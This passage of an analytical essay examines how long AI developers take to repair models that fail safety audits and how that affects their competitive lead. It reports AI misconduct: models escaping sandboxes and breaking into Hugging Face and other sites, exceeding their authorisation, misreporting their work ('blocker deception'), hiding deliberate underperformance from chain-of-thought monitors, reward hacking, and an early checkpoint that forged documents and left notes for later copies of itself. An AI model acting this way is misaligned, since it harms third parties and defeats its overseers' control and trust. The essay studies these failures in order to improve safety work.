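Before release, however, rivals can't distil a model, because they can't send it prompts. If a developer stops for two months to repair a model, its rivals can keep distilling its older public model but not the one under repair. Distillation therefore shortens the release lead but leaves the development lead mostly intact.

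Open-weight releases help every developer at once, because any company that downloads a strong open-weight model can skip pre-training and spend its money on improving the model. Vipra and Korinek describe how researchers built many variants of LLaMA after Meta shared it in 2023. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so if the leader stopped for two months, open-weight models would close roughly half the gap to its public model. They wouldn't overtake it, but a company that added its own methods to an open-weight model might.

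Theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it works, could erase much of a lead overnight. The thief could run the model without paying to train it and distil it with no limit on the number of prompts. Some of the lead would survive, because the thief would still need the chips to run the model and the expertise to build its successor.

Holding a model back does not protect it from theft, because its weights are still on the developer's computers. A two-month repair gives a thief two more months to steal the faulty version, possibly before it has adequate safeguards. A developer can also use a stop to reduce this danger. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei says better security for the model's weights was a main reason for Anthropic's six-week delay. According to Mathur, the company has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive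 models and has fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues.

### AI systems that do AI research

All of this would matter less if the leader's own models sped up its research so much that rivals never caught up. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* "Led" means that the model completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company based the figure on Slack messages and other internal records, and that it admits there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI-generated work is risky.

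A model can lead a quarter of the tasks in a project without making the project much faster. If it writes the code but people still have to review it, the work moves only as fast as they can review. This has already happened at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Research has a similar limit. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* rates Claude as at least as good as skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue.

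Anthropic has reported no sustained doubling of its speed of progress. METR's estimate of the company's recent speed-up was close to a doubling but very uncertain. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers models up to Claude Opus 4.6, criticised Anthropic for relying on staff surveys, because people find it hard to judge such effects accurately. It also warned that research could speed up substantially well before AI does all of it.

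Cunningham and colleagues ask when this process would sustain itself, so that progress accelerates even if the developer adds no staff or compute. In their model this happens if:

r × p × 6.5 > 1

The return to research, r, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so r is about 1. The 6.5 is the same number as before, now applied to better methods instead of more compute. With these values, p, the proportional gain in research productivity from one extra index point, has to exceed about 15%.

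Their estimate of p is 9%. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and the company's models had improved by 16 points since February 2025, so each point multiplied productivity by the sixteenth root of four, or 1.09. The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and p seems to be rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding work by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that experts at a July 2025 workshop disagreed about how likely a dramatic acceleration is, and the newer numbers don't resolve that disagreement.

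Even above the threshold, a lead measured in months need not grow. Suppose two companies have the same staff, compute and methods, and one is two months behind the other. The follower will get the same help from its own model in two months that the leader gets from its model today. If progress speeds up from 14 points a year to 29, the gap in score grows from 2.3 points to 4.8, but the follower still needs two months to close it. Cunningham and colleagues reasonably worry that small technical gaps could turn into large differences in power, but acceleration alone doesn't give the leader more time to repair a model.

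The lead would lengthen if being ahead gave the leader something the follower won't have at the same stage, such as a larger share of the world's chips. It would shrink if the follower could use the leader's released models in its own research. The spread of ideas between companies also works against a widening lead. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model with several developers to show that shared improvements can make progress self-amplifying across the field even when no single developer could achieve this alone. In that case all the developers speed up, and none necessarily gets further ahead of the others.

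The time a developer loses in a two-month stop therefore depends on how much of the work stops. If all research stops, it loses the full two months. If the developer only withholds a new model from its own researchers, who carry on with the old one, it loses much less. Suppose the new model is three points better than the old one and each point raises researchers' productivity by 9%. The new model would then have made them about 30% more productive. Without it, they need two months for work that would have taken about six and a half weeks, so the developer falls behind by roughly two weeks. At 15% per point, the loss would be about three weeks.

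## What repairing a model that fails an audit takes

The two-month stop in those examples was an assumption. Real repairs probably take anywhere from a few days to many months, depending mainly on how much of the training the developer has to repeat. The developer may not know how much that is when the audit fails, because a failed test reveals the bad behaviour but not its cause.

### Safeguards around the model

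The quickest repair is to restrict what the model can do or who can use it, without changing the model itself. The developer can cut off its internet access, limit a risky ability to approved customers, filter requests or use a second model to monitor its actions.

Adding a written instruction takes very little time and can help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which several models did office tasks with ambiguous instructions and many chances to do damage. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak, in 18.8% of cases. When the company added a policy on which actions need the user's approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model with different training, did better than this even without the policy, at 3.4%, and its rate with the policy was 3.0%.

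OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a larger repair. The company had paused internal use of a model that could work alone for long periods because the model had bypassed restrictions to finish its tasks. Before restoring access, OpenAI turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to retain its instructions during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, and gave users better tools for inspecting the model's work.

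To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This was a fairly weak test, because the model did not necessarily repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay.

OpenAI announced a mathematical result by the model about two months before 20 July 2026, when it wrote that access had been back for several weeks. If the pause began after that announcement, it lasted less than six weeks, which puts a rough limit on how long the repair took.

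Developers can repair defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) faster still. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, adds a defence and tests again. For GPT-5.6, it also used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on any request. A company with 10,000 of these chips could do that much searching in about three days.

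Safeguards are a better repair for a dangerous ability than for bad behaviour, because they can only contain bad behaviour, not remove it. Many monitors also rely on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. A repair that depends on monitoring may therefore work for one model but fail for its successor.

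### Further post-training

If the fault is in the model's behaviour, the developer can train the model further to correct it. The developer collects situations in which the model fails, then rewards better responses or trains the model directly on good examples.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested how well repair works when AI systems do the research. They picked ten known failures, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, they chose a small open-weight model with a lot of room to improve. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on the failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The agents could see one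 another's code and results.

The score came from three to five benchmarks per failure. On each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

closed fraction = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raises a score from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1. The overall score was the geometric mean of the fractions closed on each benchmark, and it dropped to zero if the score on any benchmark didn't improve, so an agent couldn't score well by fixing one version of a failure and ignoring the others. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

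The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a benchmark that the agents never saw. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A developer that trains a model against only the test it failed will probably fix little beyond that test.

For seven of the failures, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop a method. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. It still suggests that agents can search for repairs quickly and cheaply, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 for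 a human researcher.

The repairs may have weakened instruction following, where scores fell in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the check on general abilities because the tests were too small to distinguish drops of this size from chance. A company that wanted to sell the repaired model would have to find out whether the losses were real and correct them if so, which would add to the repair time.

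Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to a real repair. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions, and the best one scored 65% on an automated audit covering all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The 65% is probably slightly inflated, since Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit. Even so, the repair itself, F in the formula for the safety margin, could take as little as a few days if the failure is well understood and an automated test can measure it.

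None of this shows that agents can repair a failure nobody has discovered, because without a benchmark they have nothing to optimise. Some failures may appear only after a model has worked alone for days, and each attempt to repair one would need a long test. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether their repairs survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Claude models proposed the repairs, checked the code and ran the behavioural audits, so a fault could get past all of them if they share a blind spot.

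### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

Further training adds a correction on top of whatever caused the fault. A developer that finds the cause can instead go back to a checkpoint from before the fault appeared, change the data or rewards, and repeat the later training.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a plan that relies on this kind of repair. The developer audits the model at several points during post-training, using many methods in parallel. Some test its behaviour with hostile or unusual prompts, and others examine its internal computations. If a check finds a warning sign, the developer looks for the cause, goes back as far in post-training as necessary, changes the training and tries again. The developer repeats this until the model appears to be well aligned, and continues to monitor it after release.

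To find the cause, researchers can read reinforcement learning logs, search the training data and test earlier checkpoints. In easy cases they only need to remove a batch of badly labelled examples or redesign one reward. When Anthropic tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found signs that the model was exploiting the grading of coding tasks instead of solving them properly. Changes to the training reduced this behaviour but did not eliminate it.

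The plan assumes that ordinary methods can align a model of roughly human ability, though not on every attempt, and that some known check can catch a dangerously misaligned model before it does irreversible harm. Anthropic doesn't expect to have a theory soon that predicts which attempts will succeed, so it accepts trial and error, even though this makes its arguments for safety weaker.

Anthropic considers no single auditing method reliable enough, but expects that about half a dozen good ones together would be. If six checks were independent and each missed half of all misaligned models, only 1 in 64 misaligned models would pass all six. Real checks are unlikely to be fully independent, since a model that recognises tests, for example, might pass several of them by doing so.

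Each repetition of the loop also makes the checks less trustworthy, because the developer keeps changing the model until it passes. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent and varied checks could plausibly repeat the loop thousands of times without much harm. With only two or three checks, even a handful of rounds could produce a model that is still misaligned but evades them. Anthropic expects the approach to become less reliable once models reason much better than people, because such models might get past the checks in ways no human tester had thought of.

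How long a repair takes depends on how much training comes after the checkpoint the developer goes back to. Anthropic warns that each round of repair could mean discarding large parts of an expensive run. Going back may take longer now than it did in 2025, because post-training has become a larger part of development. Bloomberg reported a gap of nearly two months between GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, but that time can't be attributed to repair alone, because the new model also had other improvements.

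### Repeating pre-training or abandoning the model

Some faults may come from pre-training. For instance, a model might have learned dangerous knowledge from its original data, and its developer might want to train it again without those texts. OpenAI lists changes to the composition of pre-training data among the improvements behind GPT-6 Astra's better alignment.

A developer can't make such a change to a finished model without repeating pre-training. That can take months, according to Amodei, and the developer then has to repeat the post-training and the audits. Rivals took a median of 3.4 months to match the record-setting models of 2024 to 2026, so a developer that repeated pre-training would usually lose first place.

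Training a new base model might not remove the fault. If the model learned the behaviour from a badly designed reward in post-training, a new base model will learn it too. Sometimes nobody knows which stage of training caused the fault. OpenAI is still investigating why GPT-6 Astra gained so much control over its chain of thought. This control increased during reinforcement learning, and the company is fairly confident that neither the model's architecture nor direct grading of the reasoning explains it. OpenAI released Astra with additional monitoring and is studying whether it can reverse the change in future training runs.

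The developer can also abandon the model. That takes no time and ends the risk from using it, but leaves the developer with only its older model until a successor is ready. A successor trained the same way may have the same fault. Under Anthropic's plan, a developer whose attempts keep failing in the same way should change its approach and explain, as well as it can, why alignment seems so difficult.

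### Why a pass after repair is weaker evidence

A model that passes an audit only after a repair is less likely to be safe than one that passed the first time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of a developer's new models are misaligned, and that its audit catches 90% of those and never fails an aligned model. Of 1,000 models, all 900 aligned ones pass, as do 10 of the 100 misaligned ones. A model that passes its first audit therefore has a 1.1% chance of being misaligned.

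A model that has failed an audit deserves more suspicion. If there is a 50% chance that it is still misaligned after the repair, and the audit works as well as before, a pass lowers that chance to 9%. But the repair may also have taught the model to avoid what the audit looks for. If the audit now catches only half of misaligned models, the chance that the model is misaligned after a pass is 33%.

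It is hard to tell whether a repair has removed a fault or only hidden it, because the test results look the same. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an attempt to tell the difference, made with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception and similar behaviour. The two organisations measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters for its task. OpenAI then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read a set of principles against deception and reason about them before acting.

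The training seemed to work. Across 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Different researchers had built these tests separately from the training material, so the models had learned more than how to handle the training examples. Rare but serious failures remained.

However, deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2% on conversations resembling ordinary use of ChatGPT. OpenAI measured this differently, so the two reductions are not directly comparable, and OpenAI did not fully understand why the second was smaller. One possible reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which increased after the anti-scheming training.

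To see whether this affected behaviour, the researchers edited the models' chains of thought. Removing reasoning about a test made covert actions more common, and inserting it made them less common. Part of the roughly thirtyfold reduction may therefore come from models that behave well because they expect a test, though the published rates don't show how much. OpenAI also found that reinforcement learning without anti-scheming training raised evaluation awareness, so developers would face this problem even if they never tried to repair a model.

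Newer models recognise tests, or at least mention them, more often. In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra wrote about being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. At its maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6% of samples. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's summary, which thezvi quotes.

Evaluation awareness probably doesn't explain every improvement. OpenAI simulated 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Among the tasks in which neither model mentioned being tested, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. The models may have suspected a test without saying so, but this comparison makes a real improvement more likely.

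A model can also stop failing in one kind of situation and still fail in a similar one. OpenAI placed a forbidden target next to extremely hard hacking tasks to see whether models would attack it as a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of attempts. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not trained on this test, never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking tasks in which internet access seemed to be on by accident, and in 60 of 499 runs the model took malicious actions beyond its assignment, such as trying to get harmful code into public software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs.

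These results may overstate the danger. Astra often considered that the environment might be a simulation, and it is unclear whether Astra would have made the same attacks on real systems. So evaluation awareness can make a model look worse as well as better, and a developer could spend weeks repairing a fault that appears only in tests.

### Time and access for the repeat audit

The repeat audit should be at least as thorough as the first, but outside testers have little time for either. In July 2026 some testers sometimes had only days with a new model instead of the weeks they used to have, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often share one connection to the model with other testers, and it limits how many requests they can send.

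Harder tests are also expensive. One evaluation company would need to buy information about undisclosed software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, to build a demanding cybersecurity test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing periods are short and access is limited because testers depend on the developers. Developers give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

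Apollo had three days with a nearly finished version of GPT-6 Astra, and could read its chain of thought on only two of them. Because the audit was short and the model showed high awareness of being evaluated, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. The earlier example of a safety margin allowed two weeks for the repeat audit, several times as long as Apollo had. A developer could save time by following current practice and making the repeat audit as short as Apollo's, but it would learn less about whether the repair had worked.

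A successful repair also makes the repeat audit longer, because rare failures are harder to find. If a model fails in a fraction f of runs, the number of runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure is:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

In one of Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. By this formula, a tester needs 7 runs to catch the fault at Sol's rate and about 1,760 at Astra's. Apollo had fast access and could do that many runs. A tester with a slow, shared connection might not be able to, especially if each run takes the model several hours. Developers could solve much of this problem by giving testers more capacity or letting them work inside the company.

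Earlier testing would help as well. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal tests, before any public release. If outsiders tested models during training, they might also find faults early enough that developers would have less training to repeat.

### Patching failures one at a time

Under iterative deployment, a developer first gives a model to a few users, watches how it behaves and gradually extends access. OpenAI argues that no fixed set of tests can cover everything a model will do. Its tests before internal use missed the failures of its long-running model. Because only a limited group was using the model, under monitoring, OpenAI could stop it and build new tests from those failures. It reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

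The main objection is that a developer can keep patching individual failures without repairing their common cause. A model that breaks out of restrictions to finish its work is putting the task above what the user wants. The developer can close the route it used, or help it remember its instructions, and incidents will become rarer. But if the tendency remains, a more capable successor may find routes that nobody has thought to close. On this view, a developer that keeps seeing the same kind of failure should treat the training as the problem, even though changing it takes much longer.

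OpenAI's replay can't settle the disagreement, because it measured how many bad actions the safeguards caught, not how often the model attempted them. Fewer attempts in tests that the developer wrote after the training would be better evidence that the tendency had weakened. In one such test by OpenAI, which covered mostly low-stakes situations, GPT-6 Astra tried to get round a restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra's attacks in the AI Security Institute's simulation suggest that the tendency had not weakened.

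GPT-6.2 Astra scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading and alignment to become harder over time, and so reads the similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground.

The lead also affects which of these approaches a developer can take. With seven weeks, a developer has time to add safeguards and train against a known fault, and perhaps to repeat part of its post-training once. It would be very hard to find an unknown cause, redesign the training and test the result properly in that time.

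## What developers did when models failed

OpenAI took 50 days to replace GPT-6.1 Astra after it shelved the model in September 2026. Astra is the clearest case so far of a leading developer's model failing the developer's own audit shortly before a planned release. Developers had dealt with several other failures before Astra's, and how much each one set them back depended heavily on how early somebody noticed it.

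### An early version of Claude Opus 4

Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave Apollo Research an early checkpoint to test for deception. The checkpoint schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it "either internally or externally". Anthropic disclosed this in the model's system card, its published account of how it tested the model. In some runs the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for later copies of itself or tried to write self-spreading code. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

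Anthropic's own staff had seen similar behaviour in early checkpoints. They put it down largely to the model's readiness to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, the text that sets up a model for a particular use. They said later training had mostly removed this fault.

Anthropic did not have the lead at the time, so it would not have lost it by delaying. OpenAI's o3 led Epoch's index from April 2025, and no rival matched it for seven months. A delay would, however, have kept Anthropic's customers on an older model for longer.

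The repair probably added little time to development. Apollo tested the model while Anthropic was still training it, so Anthropic could correct the fault during the remaining training. Outsiders can't calculate the repair time because the date of Apollo's test hasn't been published. They also have to rely on Anthropic's account of the result, because the system card did not include a repeat test by Apollo on the released version.

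### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI discovered the faults of its long-running model much later, when employees were already using it. In one internal evaluation, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model and post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service. It found a faster method, but the benchmark's instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model therefore spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) and then posted the method on GitHub. Earlier models gave up at the same barrier. On another occasion, the model got past a security scanner that had blocked it, and OpenAI notes that the model openly told the user what it was doing.

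OpenAI found these problems by monitoring a limited group of users. It quickly closed the GitHub post, but other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 also came across the post while an outside company was evaluating the model, and built on the method in its own entry. The discovery was small, but it shows that a misbehaving model can reveal some of the research that keeps its developer ahead.

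OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led the public index until Anthropic's Fable 5 overtook it in June 2026. The long-running model was not on the market, so withdrawing it did not directly affect that ranking. But OpenAI's researchers lost the use of a model that had just disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture.

After a pause that probably lasted less than six weeks, OpenAI restored limited access with new tests, further training and a monitor that follows whole sessions. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. It also said that the first version was deliberately conservative and that it was still adjusting the safeguards to interrupt users less often. The safeguards in use a month later therefore differed slightly from the ones OpenAI had tested.

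OpenAI did its own check of the repair and mentions no outside tester. It rated all the bad actions that the safeguards missed as low in severity, and an outsider might have been stricter. One of these actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop. It did no damage only because it happened to time out before it ran.

### Two pauses in training

The OpenAI models that escaped from a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI did not stop them in the more than 30 hours between the escape and the break-in at Hugging Face.

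OpenAI responded by pausing some of its training for two weeks. It also stopped its research clusters from running frontier models on any job that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It later opened a more restricted way to run code and reviewed jobs one at a time before letting them resume. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that some jobs and the largest planned reinforcement learning run were still waiting to move to more secure systems on 26 August, so the interruption lasted longer than two weeks for some work. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

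At the time, OpenAI's best public model trailed Fable 5 by less than a point on Epoch's index, but the company also had an unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, which was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and took first place with it. A developer that has finished a stronger model but not yet released it can pause training for a few weeks without its customers noticing much.

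The extra caution about Astra proved justified. OpenAI confirmed in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, that the model met the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI had trained the model before release to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably and had added monitoring that could stop unauthorised activity. At first, only a group of testers could use Astra's most advanced hacking abilities.

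Containment failed again about a month after OpenAI repaired its training systems. On 20 September, a research model that was supposed to train offline got round the network restrictions and used a public chatbot. This time, OpenAI's new monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, and an employee began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours after the alert, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported.

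OpenAI then stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. GPT-6 Astra had just taken first place by a small margin. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reported that OpenAI later acknowledged the pause had hurt it competitively.

The stop lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese account of a policy statement OpenAI published in November. It would therefore have ended in early October. But Bloomberg (2026) wrote on 17 November that OpenAI had "only recently" resumed training its most capable systems. Perhaps the company restarted in stages, as it had in August, and the 11 days cover only the complete stop.

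During the pause or soon after it, OpenAI cut its training environments off from the live internet and put several layers of isolation around them. It also built what it calls a Control Room, which can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a command to stop. In September, most of the two and a half hours passed before anyone gave that command, so the Control Room would not have saved much time unless OpenAI had also decided faster.

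OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the recorded activity from the July attack. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging, but a monitor built after an attack should detect it. The incident on 20 September was a better test because the model escaped in a way that OpenAI had not planned for.

No outside body had to approve the restart after either pause. Florida's attorney general asked a state court to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI has since tightened its own rules. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run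 before continuing it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision a few hours earlier. GPT-6.1 Astra's failure was separate from the escape on 20 September, which involved a different model.

OpenAI found two main faults in internal tests. The model exceeded its authorisation, for instance by continuing a project without asking permission or by using outside tools when this was unsafe. It also misled people about what it had and hadn't done. Rai reported that it was more deceptive than its predecessor. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these two areas, although it had improved in others.

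One of the improvements may have contributed to the first fault. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was less "lazy", meaning less likely to slacken when a task became difficult. OpenAI wanted a model that could finish long tasks with little help, but a persistent model is also more likely to continue when it should stop and ask. That spring, the long-running model had misbehaved for much the same reason. This supports the objection that OpenAI had been patching individual failures without removing a common cause, though OpenAI has not established that the two models' faults had the same origin.

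The bar also depends on who will use the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that OpenAI wants its development to be safe both inside the company and when it ships a model to users. *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (AFP, 2026) includes a longer statement, in which Jain added that the bar is "extremely high" for models that OpenAI ships. A model could therefore fail the audit for release and still be good enough, by OpenAI's standards, for its own employees to use.

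#### What rivals released in the 50 days

On 28 September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's best model by two points on Epoch's index, or about 50 days of progress, but thezvi thought Anthropic was already clearly ahead with Claude Opus 5.5. Even by Epoch's estimate, a 50-day repair would have used up roughly all of OpenAI's lead.

By the time OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, Google had released Gemini 4 Carbon, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had lost first place on both Epoch's index and the Artificial Analysis index.

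It is less clear that the repair caused OpenAI to lose first place. GPT-6.1 Astra would have had to beat Fable 5.2 to keep OpenAI in front, and without a public score, nobody outside the company knows whether it could have. Incremental versions often add only a few points. Even if OpenAI had released it in October, the company might have led for only a few weeks before Anthropic overtook it.

OpenAI stayed in the market during the delay. GPT-6 Astra remained available, and by mid-November OpenAI was also selling GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller and cheaper model from the same generation as the one it had shelved. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam at less than a third of the cost. After a few weeks out of first place, OpenAI almost regained it with this release. Fable 5.2 stayed ahead on the Artificial Analysis index, but only at its highest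 setting.

#### Is GPT-6.2 Astra a repaired GPT-6.1?

GPT-6.2 Astra is probably a new model built on the same base model as GPT-6.1 Astra. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it said it would keep the base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the faults and then use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour. This amounts to returning to an earlier checkpoint and doing new post-training. But OpenAI also changed many things unrelated to the failed audit. The new model makes better slides and spreadsheets, writes cleaner code and costs 20% less per token (the small unit of text that developers charge for) than GPT-6 Astra.

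For this reason, the 50 days are only a rough measure of the repair time. GPT-6.1 Astra must have failed its tests some time before 28 September, and GPT-6.2 Astra must have passed its own some time before 17 November. OpenAI may have started work on the new version before it gave up on the old one. The 11-day training pause also took up some of the period. If it began between the escape on 20 September and the disclosure of the escape on 25 September, OpenAI couldn't train its strongest models for the first three to eight of the 50 days.

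OpenAI's safety documents do not directly show whether GPT-6.2 Astra passed the tests that its predecessor, GPT-6.1 Astra, failed. The highlights of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which thezvi reviews point by point, compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra but not with GPT-6.1 Astra, so readers have to infer the answer.

There are fairly good signs that GPT-6.2 Astra exceeds its authorisation less often than GPT-6.1 Astra, which did so often enough to fall short of the required standard and was also more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those of long tasks with tools, where exceeding authorisation would be most likely to appear. A return to GPT-6 Astra's level would repair the newest fault, even if it did not improve on what customers already had.

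The signs are worse for honest reporting. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and the system card has a section on what OpenAI calls "blocker deception". This is close to the second fault for which OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model's omissions may be rarer or milder than GPT-6.1 Astra's false accounts, or OpenAI may have accepted in November a fault that it had rejected in September. GPT-6.1 Astra's scores on the same test would be enough to tell which explanation is right.

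The new model is also harder to check. In some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, and it showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. thezvi concludes that chain-of-thought monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most, but accepts that for now monitors can still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape when they have access to both the reasoning and the actions. OpenAI also found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks and adjusted which high-risk requests it refuses, which thezvi says solved only part of the problem.

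The comparison with GPT-6 Astra sets a low standard if that model was unsafe. thezvi considers it "pretty misaligned". *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* criticises OpenAI for drawing broad conclusions about the model's alignment from tests of mundane tasks. On the day OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-6 Astra in response. In practice, the standard seems to have been that a new release should be no worse overall than the model already on sale.

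The institute also tested GPT-6.2 Astra, and thezvi discusses the findings under the heading "Misaligned!". The replacement therefore received an independent check, unlike the long-running model. But outsiders had no results for GPT-6.1 Astra to compare it with, so the test did not check the repair itself.

### Harm before release

All these cases concern whether a developer should use or release a model. However, most of the known harm in the summer of 2026 came from models during tests and training, and delaying a release would not have prevented it.

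Hugging Face was the best-known of many victims. OpenAI's agents targeted websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and broke into a German coding forum and a volunteer-run service that distributes software, according to Engadget. OpenAI also found more than 50 cases in which its agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on photo-sharing sites. Engadget describes an incident in Australia as a break-in at the public health insurance system, while AFP describes it as inappropriate access to a government health statistics portal. OpenAI apologised for informing the Australian authorities too slowly.

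In one safety audit, OpenAI reduced the models' safeguards to find out how dangerous their hacking skills were, as it explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The agents escaped the environment meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

A model can be more dangerous in an audit than as a product, because developers have to remove its safeguards to measure the most it can do, and a realistic test gives it plenty of opportunities to act. Based on its own retrospective testing, OpenAI says the safeguards on its public models at the time would have prevented the attack. If so, customers could have used the same models without causing this harm.

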